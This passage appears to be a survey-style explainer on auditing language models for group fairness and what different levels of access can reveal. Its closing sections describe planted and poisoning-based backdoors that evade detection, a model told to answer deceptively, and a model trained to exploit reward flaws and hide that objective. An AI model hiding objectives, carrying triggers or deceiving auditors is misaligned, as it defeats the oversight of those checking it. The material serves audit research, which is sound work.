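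Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested how often this matters. They had ten models score résumés and student essays, simulated many rounds of selection, and compared the resulting gaps with several measures of bias. The table shows how each measure correlates with the gap in selection rates, first among all candidates and then among qualified candidates only.

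| Measure | Résumés: all | Résumés: qualified | Essays: all | Essays: qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The rank-biserial correlation compares every candidate in group A with every candidate in group B. It equals the share of pairs in which group A's candidate scores higher minus the share in which they score lower. In the table of six candidates, group A's candidate scores higher in three of the nine pairs and lower in six, so the correlation is −1/3. Without ties, this is the ROC AUC rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The correlation probably predicts selection better because selection also depends only on the order of the scores.

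The difference in averages did badly on résumés but fairly well on essays. Cyberey and colleagues suggest this is because the résumé scores were much more skewed, with more extreme values. Ranking the candidates requires scores, so log-probabilities are useful for that even if the difference in averages is misleading.

The sensitivity score from steering is also an average change in probability. An average change of −5 points on the credit task would change no decisions if every applicant were far from the lender's threshold, but could change many if most were close to it.

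## Which fairness interventions does each level of access allow?

A user with only text can reword the prompt or override some of the answers, but neither dependably makes error rates equal across groups. With log-probabilities, the user can train a small correction that narrows the gaps with little loss of accuracy, even if the model is closed and the classifier isn't given each person's group. Last-layer hidden states give better results when labelled data is plentiful. Someone with the whole model can also remove information about race or gender from its hidden states, but this has a different aim and can leave error rates unequal.

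### Three definitions of group fairness

Suppose a lender's classifier makes a decision Ŷ about each applicant, where 1 means approval. Let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan, and let A be the applicant's group. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the same approval rate in any two groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal opportunity requires this only among people who would repay:

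P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

Equalized odds requires it separately among those who would repay and those who would not:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

In content moderation, a decision of 1 means that the system flags a comment as toxic, which is bad for the writer. Writers have a grievance when the system flags their harmless comments, so the corresponding requirement is an equal false positive rate across groups.

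These criteria can conflict. Suppose each group has 100 loan applicants, and 50 in the first group would repay but 20 in the second. A perfect classifier approves those 70 people. It satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, but the approval rates differ by 30 percentage points. To reach statistical parity by approving 50 people in the second group, the lender would have to approve 30 who won't repay. The false positive rate would then be 37.5% in the second group and zero in the first.

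### Asking for fairness in the prompt

In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, Atwood and colleagues at Google measured false alarms on Civil Comments, a public set of online comments with human labels for toxicity and for the groups each comment concerns. Using PaLM 2 S, a 2023 model, they tested both classifiers described earlier, the prompt-based one that uses label logits and the embedding-based one that uses the last-layer hidden state.

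The measure is a group's false positive rate divided by that of the corresponding majority group, which for religions is Christians. If the classifier flagged 10% of harmless comments about Christians, a ratio of 1.89 would mean it flagged 18.9% of those about Muslims.

| Comments about | Prompt-based classifier | Embedding-based classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Jews | 1.48 | 1.71 |
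| Hindus | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Transgender people | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Women | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Black people | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Latino people | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Asian people | 0.95 | 0.36 |

Training on human labels made the embedding-based classifier better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones, but it did not make the errors more equal, since many of the classifier's ratios were further from 1.

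Atwood and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt. The mildest version was "Please be as fair as possible when making a decision". A second version mentioned religious groups, and a third named the particular group, such as Jewish people. With the prompt-based classifier, these sentences either improved performance but left the ratio high, or lowered the ratio but worsened performance. The false positive rates for Muslims and Jews stayed about 40% above the rate for Christians. One reason is that group fairness depends on many decisions together, but the model classifies each comment separately, without information about how often it has flagged others. A sentence also has no adjustable setting for trading accuracy against fairness. The researchers tried only a few handwritten prompts, so better ones may exist.

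A more systematic search for prompts does better, at least on statistical parity. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, turned rows of census and credit data into text and asked models to predict, for example, whether a person earns more than $50,000. They tried three methods that need only text:

- A language model proposes a fairness instruction, sees the resulting selection rates for men and women, and tries again, for 100 rounds.
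- The prompt includes solved examples of similar people of the same sex, with a higher share of positive answers for one sex than for the other.
- The model predicts 40 people at a time, compares the selection rates, and changes some answers if they differ by more than 15 percentage points.

The table gives results for the Adult dataset, taken from the 1994 US census. Both fairness columns are ratios between men and women, so 1 means equality.

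| Model and method | Accuracy | Statistical parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary prompt | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, optimised instruction | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B, chosen examples | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary prompt | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, optimised instruction | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B, chosen examples | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
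| Claude Sonnet, ordinary prompt | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet, revising its answers | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

For Llama, statistical parity improved but equalized odds got worse. The parity figures are also somewhat too favorable, because the researchers chose among the prompts using parity measured on the test set. They checked accuracy on 50 separate labelled examples. The method with solved examples needs each person's sex at decision time, because it uses different examples for men and women.

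Users with a large training set may not need a language model for this kind of data. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight prompt-based fairness methods on GPT-4o-mini with eight fairness methods for conventional classifiers. On COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend, the racial gap in favourable predictions was 61 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt and averaged 39 with the fairness methods. Conventional classifiers had a gap of 29 points without a fairness method and 12 with one. Across all six tasks, conventional methods were also 11% more accurate. Testing GPT-5 and three other stronger models on two of the tasks did not change the overall result.

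Li and colleagues attribute some of the earlier good results to test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and class. When they switched from such a set to one with natural proportions, the average gap in selection rates more than doubled. How prompting compares with conventional classifiers also depends on the amount of training data. Li and colleagues trained their conventional classifiers on 80% of each dataset, which is tens of thousands of people for Adult, while each prompt held 16 examples. When Cherepanova and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on only 50 examples, prompting often matched or beat it.

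Fairness instructions may also stop working when the rest of the prompt changes. Karvonen and Marks included such instructions in their prompts but still found the hiring gaps when the prompts contained realistic job details.

### Correcting the scores

A user who sees only text answers, but knows which group each case concerns, can even out error rates between groups by overruling some answers at random. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic comments about each of two groups, but 10% of harmless comments about the first and 20% about the second. Ignoring a random half of the flags for the second group lowers its false positive rate to 10%, but also lowers the share of toxic comments caught for that group from 80% to 40%. A user with scores can instead raise the second group's threshold, which removes the least certain flags first and normally loses far fewer correct ones.

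If the group is known at decision time, using a separate threshold for each group is close to optimal. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) proves that the most accurate classifier under a fixed set of group fairness constraints generally has one threshold per group, with a random choice for people exactly at the threshold. Randomised adjustments of this kind go back to 2016, when Hardt, Price and Srebro showed that such adjustments can equalise error rates without retraining the model, as *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) recounts.

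*CAFP* (2026) compares several fairness methods. Three well-known ways of adjusting a finished classifier's outputs need no access to its internals, but they do need each person's group at decision time. In many settings the group is unknown or the law forbids using it. Adversarial representation learning, which trains a model so that a second model can't recover the group, needs access to the model's internals but not the person's group at decision time.

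Atwood and colleagues therefore used an attribute-blind correction. A small second model reads the comment and produces its own probabilities for "toxic" and "harmless". The system multiplies these by the original probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1, which is the same as adding the two models' log-odds. For example, an original score of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. If the second model's odds are 0.5, the combined odds are 1.5 and the new score is 0.60. The correction needs no group label at decision time because the second model has learned which kinds of text get too many false alarms.

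They train the correction by minimising

KL(corrected ‖ original) + λD

The first term keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones. D is the MinDiff penalty, which Google researchers had developed for conventional classifiers. It measures the distance between the score distributions of harmless comments about a minority group and harmless comments about the majority, using the same kind of statistic as Model Equality Testing but on scores instead of tokens. If the distributions are equal, D is zero, and any threshold gives both groups the same false positive rate. Raising λ makes the false positive rates more equal but usually lowers the ROC AUC, so the user can choose the trade-off between them.

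The correction improved the prompt-based classifier's fairness without severely reducing its performance, which none of the added sentences did. Its input is a numerical description of the comment, such as PaLM's last-layer hidden states. For APIs that return logits but no hidden states, the researchers used a public embedding model trained on Google News, which turns a text into 128 numbers. The results with this model were only slightly worse.

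The outside embeddings also let Atwood and colleagues fit the correction to PaLM 2 S and then apply it to the larger PaLM 2 L without further training. It still made the false positive rates more equal, but it reduced performance more than it had on PaLM 2 S. They suggest that one correction might work for any model that returns logits. The evidence so far is one transfer between two models of the same family, on one English dataset.

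### Asking the model for the group as well

If the classifier doesn't know a person's group, the most accurate fair decision depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group. For statistical parity, one can derive this in a few steps. Approving applicant x instead of rejecting them changes expected accuracy by

P(Y = 1 | x) − P(Y = 0 | x) = 2P(Y = 1 | x) − 1

By Bayes' rule, the approval also changes the difference between the two groups' approval rates, in proportion to

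r(x) = P(A = 1 | x)/P(A = 1) − P(A = 2 | x)/P(A = 2)

The best rule for a given limit on that difference approves the applicants who add enough accuracy for their effect on it:

approve if P(Y = 1 | x) − λ·r(x) > ½

where λ is large enough to bring the difference within the limit.

Suppose the groups are equal in size, group 1 has the higher approval rate, and λ = 0.05. Two applicants are equally likely to repay.

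| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of repaying | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Probability of being in group 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| r(x) | 0.9/0.5 − 0.1/0.5 = 1.6 | 0.1/0.5 − 0.9/0.5 = −1.6 |
| Score after penalty | 0.55 − 0.08 = 0.47 | 0.55 + 0.08 = 0.63 |
| Decision | reject | approve |

Any correction that uses only the probability of repaying would have to treat these two people the same. If the lender knew the groups for certain, r(x) would be 2 or −2, and the rule would become separate thresholds of 0.60 and 0.40. An attribute-blind rule of this kind still treats people differently by group, based on a guess about which group they belong to.

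A poor guess leads to wrong decisions. If the first applicant's probability of being in group 1 were really 0.6, the penalty would be 0.02 and the lender should approve the loan. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) proves that its version of this rule, LinearPost, guarantees fairness if the group predictions are multicalibrated, meaning they are right on average within many subsets of the inputs as well as overall. The rule is also the most accurate possible if the predictions are the best anyone could make from x.

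Equal opportunity and equalized odds require slightly more information. Approving applicant x affects the false positive rate of group 1 in proportion to the probability that x is in group 1 and would not repay, so the rule requires the joint probability P(A, Y | x). Summing this over the groups gives P(Y | x), so the classifier requires no other information about the applicant.

Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, obtain these probabilities by asking the language model. One way is a single multiple-choice question whose options combine class and group, such as "The income is >$50k and the race is White". Another is to split the question using

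P(A, Y | x) = P(Y | x) · P(A | Y, x)

The user first asks the model for the income class, then asks "Given the income is >$50k, what is the race?", and then asks the same question for the lower class. If the text makes the group obvious, as a biography that says "she" does, the user only needs to ask one question about the class and one about the group. The user records the log-probabilities of the option letters and corrects them with a logistic regression fitted to labelled examples. Finally, the user trains a small fair classifier on the corrected values.

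The method Xian and colleagues used requires log-probabilities but no hidden states, so it worked with GPT-4o. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens, and one of the tasks had 28 classes, so some option letters could be missing. Xian and colleagues gave each missing option a log-probability of −50, which makes its probability practically zero. For APIs that return no log-probabilities, they suggest repeated sampling or asking the model to state its confidence.

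They tested the approach on five datasets, with three open models as well as GPT-4o.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Race, five categories |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant reoffends | African-American or Caucasian |
| BiasBios | Which of 28 occupations a biography describes | Sex |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Five religions it may mention |

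The paper combines the elicited probabilities with three fairness algorithms, including MinDiff and LinearPost, and plots accuracy against the remaining unfairness. The method worked on all five datasets, and more capable language models tended to give better results.

One check of whether the questions about group were necessary was to repeat the experiments with only the class probabilities. Results got worse in nearly all cases, as the example of the two applicants would suggest. The exceptions were on COMPAS, BiasBios and CivilComments. On COMPAS, the model was bad at guessing race from the other details. A classifier trained on its answers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each group) of 0.656, where 0.5 is chance.

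On BiasBios, a logistic regression predicted a person's sex from the log-probabilities for occupation alone with a balanced accuracy of 0.877, compared with 0.996 when it also had the answers to the question about sex. Some of this predictability is unavoidable, because some occupations have many more women than men. But a user who asks only about occupation can still guess sex from the scores most of the time.

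### When last-layer states are worth having

With last-layer hidden states, a user can include a fairness penalty when training a classifier. Atwood and colleagues minimised the usual classification loss plus λ times the MinDiff penalty. For the embedding-based classifier, this generally balanced performance and fairness better than correcting the scores afterwards. The prompt-based classifier can't use this method because it involves no training.

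Whether hidden states beat elicited probabilities depends mostly on the amount of labelled data. On the Adult dataset, Xian and colleagues trained fair classifiers on elicited probabilities, the original data and hidden states, using training sets of different sizes, and scored the whole curve of accuracy against unfairness. The elicited probabilities were four numbers per person, one for each combination of sex and income class. The processed original data had 97 numbers per person, and the hidden states of Llama 3.1 had 4,096 in the 8B model and 8,192 in the 70B model.

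| Labelled examples | Best input for statistical parity and equalized odds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 1,000 | Elicited probabilities |
| A moderate number | Original data columns |
| Many | Last-layer hidden states |

In the main experiments, which deliberately used small training sets (2,000 people for Adult), elicited probabilities beat hidden states. A classifier trained on hidden states has thousands of weights, so it overfits a few hundred examples. A classifier trained on elicited probabilities has only four inputs and can't overfit that way. Those four inputs limited it as the training set grew, so its performance stopped improving while performance with hidden states continued to rise.

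Xian and colleagues averaged the last-layer hidden states over all tokens in the prompt, so the averages could contain details missing at the final position. The elicited probabilities came from several differently worded questions. The comparison is therefore not quite between logits and the hidden state they come from.

Which of the two kinds of grey-box access suits a user depends on how much labelled data they have. A hospital with 300 labelled records would gain little from hidden states, but a social network with 400,000 labelled comments probably would benefit.

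### Removing race and gender from the hidden states

White-box access allows changes to the model's own computation. Karvonen and Marks begin by computing the average hidden state for inputs about each of two groups, such as men and women. The difference between the averages, after dividing each number by its standard deviation and scaling the result to length one, is a direction u. They then move every hidden state v to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

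v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint. If the group averages along u are 3 and −1, every state ends up at 1. They do this for race and gender, at every token and in every layer.

On realistic hiring prompts, this reduced the gaps in interview rates to under one percentage point in most cases and to at most 2.5 points in all cases. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly.

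| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Moving the states to the midpoint is less disruptive than setting the component along u to zero, which left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Equalising a state along one direction doesn't remove all information about the group, even when it changes the model's behaviour. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested this on Llama 2 7B by changing gender in its hidden states and then training new probes to recover the original gender. Probes recovered gender from unmodified states 78.1% of the time. Adding a steering vector switched the model's preference to words of the other gender in 92.6% of cases, yet new probes then recovered the original gender 99.3% of the time.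 The paper's nonlinear method lowered this to 63.3%, but also made probes for the person's profession 6.7 percentage points less accurate.

Even perfectly removing group information would not guarantee group fairness. Karvonen and Marks compare identical résumés with different names, and their method makes the model treat those résumés alike. But if the lender's two groups contain 50 and 20 people who would repay, a model that has no information about group and predicts repayment perfectly still approves 50 from one and 20 from the other, so it violates statistical parity as much as before. If applicants from one group have sparser credit histories, a model that ignores group may also make more mistakes about them. LinearPost closes such gaps by using the best available estimate of the person's group, which is the information that concept removal is meant to destroy. Developers may therefore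 need opposite interventions depending on whether they want equal treatment of identical résumés or equal error rates.

### Pruning neurons and attention heads

Pruning sets parts of a model to zero. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tried it on Llama 3 8B. When a user asked what to offer a seller, the model suggested lower prices if the seller's name was common among Black Americans than if it was common among White Americans. The researchers scored each neuron by its contribution to the output, then removed neurons that ranked in the top 40% for the first set of names but outside the top 35% for the second. They also tried removing attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens.

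The table shows the average price difference between the two sets of names, divided by the standard deviation of prices. Zero means no gap.

| Prompts used to choose what to remove | Neurons removed | Attention heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same prompt | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| The same request about other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Other topics, such as finance and services | −0.37 | −0.57 |

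At least 98% of the pruned models' answers were still plausible prices. But pruning reduced the gap less when the test differed more from the prompts used for pruning. Ma and colleagues conclude that racial bias is partly specific to context and that the law should hold companies responsible when they use a model for a particular purpose. Those companies often access the model through an API, which doesn't let them prune it. The nearest substitute is to correct the model's scores, and they can fit that correction to their own use.

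Removing attention heads may work better with a more thorough search for which heads to remove. *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, 2025) uses an optimisation method to search for the best combination and reports reductions in gender bias of up to 40%.

More recent work shows that pruning can easily backfire. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, looked for the neurons whose activity changed most when a prompt said, for example, "Muslim" instead of "Christian". They set between 1 and 40 of these neurons to zero in three small models. Llama 3.2 1B kept an average of 99.49% of its performance on benchmarks of general ability.

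The effect on bias was erratic. The bias score comes from multiple-choice questions about stereotypes in the BBQ dataset. The text of the questions used doesn't contain the answer, and the score is positive if the model leans towards the stereotype.

| Model | Neurons removed | Religious bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 5.33% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 3.67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40 | 6.67% |
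| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 6.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 6.67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 1.50% |

On questions whose text does contain the answer, removing 20 neurons from the 3B model changed the score from 3.84% to −1.67%, so its answers now leaned against the stereotype. Martra and colleagues explain that they selected neurons by the size of their response, not its sign, so the set mixed neurons that strengthen a stereotype with neurons that suppress it. In one test, removing five neurons related to race made a story about a police officer and a Black man less violent but added racial hostility to a story about a Latino family. White-box access allowed the researchers to remove neurons, but it wasn't enough to identify which ones to remove.

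### What access to the model can't supply

Every method that equalises rates needs examples with known groups, at least to check the result. A model's own guesses about group membership are a poor replacement where they are often wrong, as on COMPAS. The samples also have to be fairly large. An auditor needs about 350 harmless comments from each group for the difference between false positive rates of 10% and 15% to be twice its standard error. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) tries to avoid group labels by using people's written profiles to decide what to erase from the hidden states. On Stack Overflow data, one version reduced a gap in true positive rates from 4.5 to 1.5 points and lowered the score on the main task by 1.7 points. On data from a sister site, Super User, another version widened the gap from 6.0 to 7.3 points.

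Someone also has to decide which groups to check. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models favour female and Black job candidates and penalise disabled ones. It traces this to alignment training, which shifted the models' internal representation of disability towards lower chances of being hired and those of gender and race towards higher chances. An auditor who tested only race and gender would miss the penalty for disability, and Karvonen and Marks do not remove a direction for it.

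Equal opportunity and equalized odds also depend on accurate outcome labels. Suppose that 20 of 100 comments about each of two religions are toxic, and that raters also mislabel ten harmless comments about the second religion as toxic. A classifier that reproduces the raters' labels exactly has a measured false positive rate of zero for both religions. Its true rate for the second is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, and a correction based on the same labels would not fix that error. This is a concern with Civil Comments, where Atwood and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if even one rater thought so. Statistical parity needs no outcome labels, which is one reason Cherepanova and colleagues chose it.

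Choosing a fairness criterion requires a value judgment, even with more access to the model. When Cherepanova and colleagues gave Mistral 7B chosen examples on a newer census dataset, the statistical parity ratio rose from 0.86 to 0.99, but the equalized odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the user owes the people being classified.

Equalized odds also conflicts with predictive parity, which requires that approved applicants in each group be equally likely to repay. If the lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't in both groups, 40 of the 50 approved applicants in the first group will repay, but only 16 of the 32 in the second. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) seeks compromises that roughly satisfy several criteria at once. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained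 Optimization* uses an impossibility result to argue that the user has to choose the constraints before fitting the correction, so a developer can't adjust a classifier once and expect it to meet whatever standard a regulator later picks.

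## What do logits and last-layer hidden states leave hidden?

Logits and last-layer hidden states show how a model scores the next token on the inputs someone has tried, but not what data the model learned from, what filters surround it, how it computes those scores or what it would do with other inputs. Access to the whole model can reveal some of this, but auditors often learn little from it. On a 2026 benchmark of 56 models with planted behaviours, the best text-only tools found more of them than any tool that reads or changes hidden states.

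| What stays hidden | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the system around the model | Filters, the system prompt, training data | The provider's code and records |
| Earlier steps in the computation | Which details of a loan application led to "No" | Earlier hidden states and the ability to change them |
| Behaviour on untried inputs | A phrase that makes the model approve any loan | The right input, or sometimes the weights |

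### Outside the model

Suppose the moderator submits a comment and gets a refusal. The refusal may have come from the model, or from a filter that blocked the comment before it reached the model or replaced the model's answer afterwards. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with black-box access can't study such filters separately from the rest of the system. Logits can sometimes help. If the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.95 but the moderator still got a refusal, something after the model probably replaced the answer.

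Model weights don't include the provider's filters, which are separate programs, or its system prompt. An auditor who runs downloaded weights is therefore testing a different system from the one the provider's customers use. In theory, a complete next-token distribution is enough to identify the system prompt, but existing methods recover prompts from outputs only some of the time.

The logits and weights also don't contain the training data, except for the traces it leaves in the model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues describe audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that earlier checks had overlooked. An auditor with the data can also look for copyrighted or poisoned documents, and for test questions that would make the model's benchmark scores meaningless. Information about how the developer collected the data can suggest what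 to test. For example, if most of the people who rated the model's answers were from one country, the auditor might start with questions on which that country's views are unusual.

### How the model reached its answer

Each layer adds something to the hidden state, so the last-layer state (before normalisation) is a running total. Someone who sees only the total can't tell what went into it. Suppose a higher first number in the hidden state makes approving a loan more probable. One model adds 3 to that number for the applicant's income and subtracts 1 for their postcode. Another adds 2 for income and nothing for the postcode. Both totals are 2, and the models give this applicant the same logits.

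An auditor could tell these two models apart by changing the postcode and asking again. This is harder when the cue is spread across many details of the application, as gender often is. Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. They add that developers who know the tests can adjust the outputs without fixing the cause.

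Language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them, so asking the model is not a reliable alternative. Someone with the weights can rerun the prompt and record every intermediate value, but then has to work out which of the millions mattered.

### Information the model has but may not use

The usual way to search hidden states is with a probe. If a probe predicts loan applicants' gender from a hidden state with 95% accuracy, the state contains information about gender, but the model's loan decision may not depend on it. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) calls this gap between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method.

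In the four-token model, for example, a probe could read the first hidden number perfectly, even though that number has no effect on the odds of "Yes" against "No".

At the last layer, anyone who knows the unembedding matrix can calculate whether a direction found by a probe affects the label odds. Those odds depend on the normalised state only through its dot product with the difference between the matrix's rows for "Yes" and "No". Moving the state along the probe's direction therefore changes the odds only if the dot product of that direction and the difference is not zero. Even if it is zero, the model may have used the same information in earlier layers. There, attention and many nonlinear steps come between the state and the logits, so the auditor has to change the state and measure the effect on the odds.

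Before that, it helps to check the probe for memorisation using random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, for probes that predict a word's part of speech from its hidden state in ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared.

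| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three look equally good on the real task, but the large network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. The control also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on real tags and on random tags was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

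*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. Even a perfect control task would test only the probe, not what the model does with the information.

### What changing the hidden state adds

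*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property, such as part of speech, by removing that property from the hidden states and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. High probe accuracy did not reliably show that the model used a property for its main task.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made a more detailed comparison with Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively, and took an existing probe for truth. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions called features, chosen from thousands. Feature i contributes roughly

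fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

to the probe's score, where fᵢ is how active the feature is, dᵢ is its direction and w is the list of the probe's weights. They ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance alone would give fewer than one.

Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own score by 24%, but removing the shared ones changed it by only 5%.

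This result is partly due to selection, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The gap was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other (12.2% against 8.5%). In a further test that avoids this problem, they chose 16 features by how much each contributed to the probe's score, taking its activity into account. Removing these flipped 17.6% of answers, while removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe flipped 6.1%. A probe can therefore help find what the model uses, but its weights alone do this poorly.

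Out of 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct, and only 4 flipped from "False" to "True". The flips therefore didn't make the model more honest.

Intervention can also miss information that the model uses. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) explains how this happens when a model stores the same information twice. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state both encode dialect, but later layers read only the first and the probe relies on the second. Setting the second to zero makes the probe fail without changing the output, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the model ignores dialect.

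The states that a probe reads best may also have no effect on the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, probes could accurately read the count from the final-layer states for image regions showing objects, but those states had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the states for the same regions did affect the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. An auditor who receives only last-layer states could mistake information that a probe can read for information that the model uses, and would have no way to check.

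Knowing that a model uses some information isn't always enough to correct the model. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied the errors of medical language models. Erasing the direction a probe had found lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the direction was involved in how the model did the task. But adding a fixed steering vector did not correct the errors.

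### Rare triggers

Some behaviour appears only on inputs that an auditor is unlikely to try. If one input in a million triggers it, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. If all 10,000 tests pass, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Logits help if the hidden behaviour also shifts them slightly on ordinary text, as fine-tuning on a narrow subject often does. But a model can have normal logits on every input that doesn't trigger the behaviour.

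A backdoor is a mechanism of this kind that someone has planted on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

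They prove two theorems about whether the bank could notice. The first covers a bank that can only query the classifier:

*If one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect from queries.*

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. A polynomial-time algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, so the theorem doesn't apply to a bank with unlimited computing power. Without that power, the bank can't feasibly find a single application on which the backdoored classifier and a clean version differ, even if it can query both. The theorem is about classifiers that return only a decision, but logits wouldn't help detect this kind of backdoor, since the original classifier still handles every input that lacks the trigger.

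A bank with the weights might notice this first backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide its mechanism inside the network. Their second theorem covers a bank that has both the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose weights the company draws at random and never trains. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, the company can plant a backdoor that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect, just by tampering with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another one-layer network under a different hardness assumption.

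The second theorem shows that full access is not always enough to detect a backdoor, but it doesn't cover modern language models, whose developers train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. They also suggest defences that don't rely on detection. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the company ran the training correctly. The bank could also add random noise to each application several times and average the decisions, which neutralises backdoors that need only small changes to an application. However, an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

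*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies a more common type of backdoor, in which the attacker influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If those examples teach the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded on an easy secret rule, and both stayed at chance on a cryptographically hard one.

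Kaneko's argument doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attackers tamper with the random numbers or the model itself. It also doesn't help an auditor find out whether a model has a backdoor, because the defender starts with examples already sorted into triggers and non-triggers. The argument requires those examples and the training procedure but not the model's weights, so the auditor's main problem here is a lack of data.

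### Auditors against sandbagging models

Auditing games are one way to measure how much access helps. Researchers train a model with a hidden property, and other people try to find it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how developers reward models and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. A count of successful teams can't separate the effect of access from the effects of data, time or skill.

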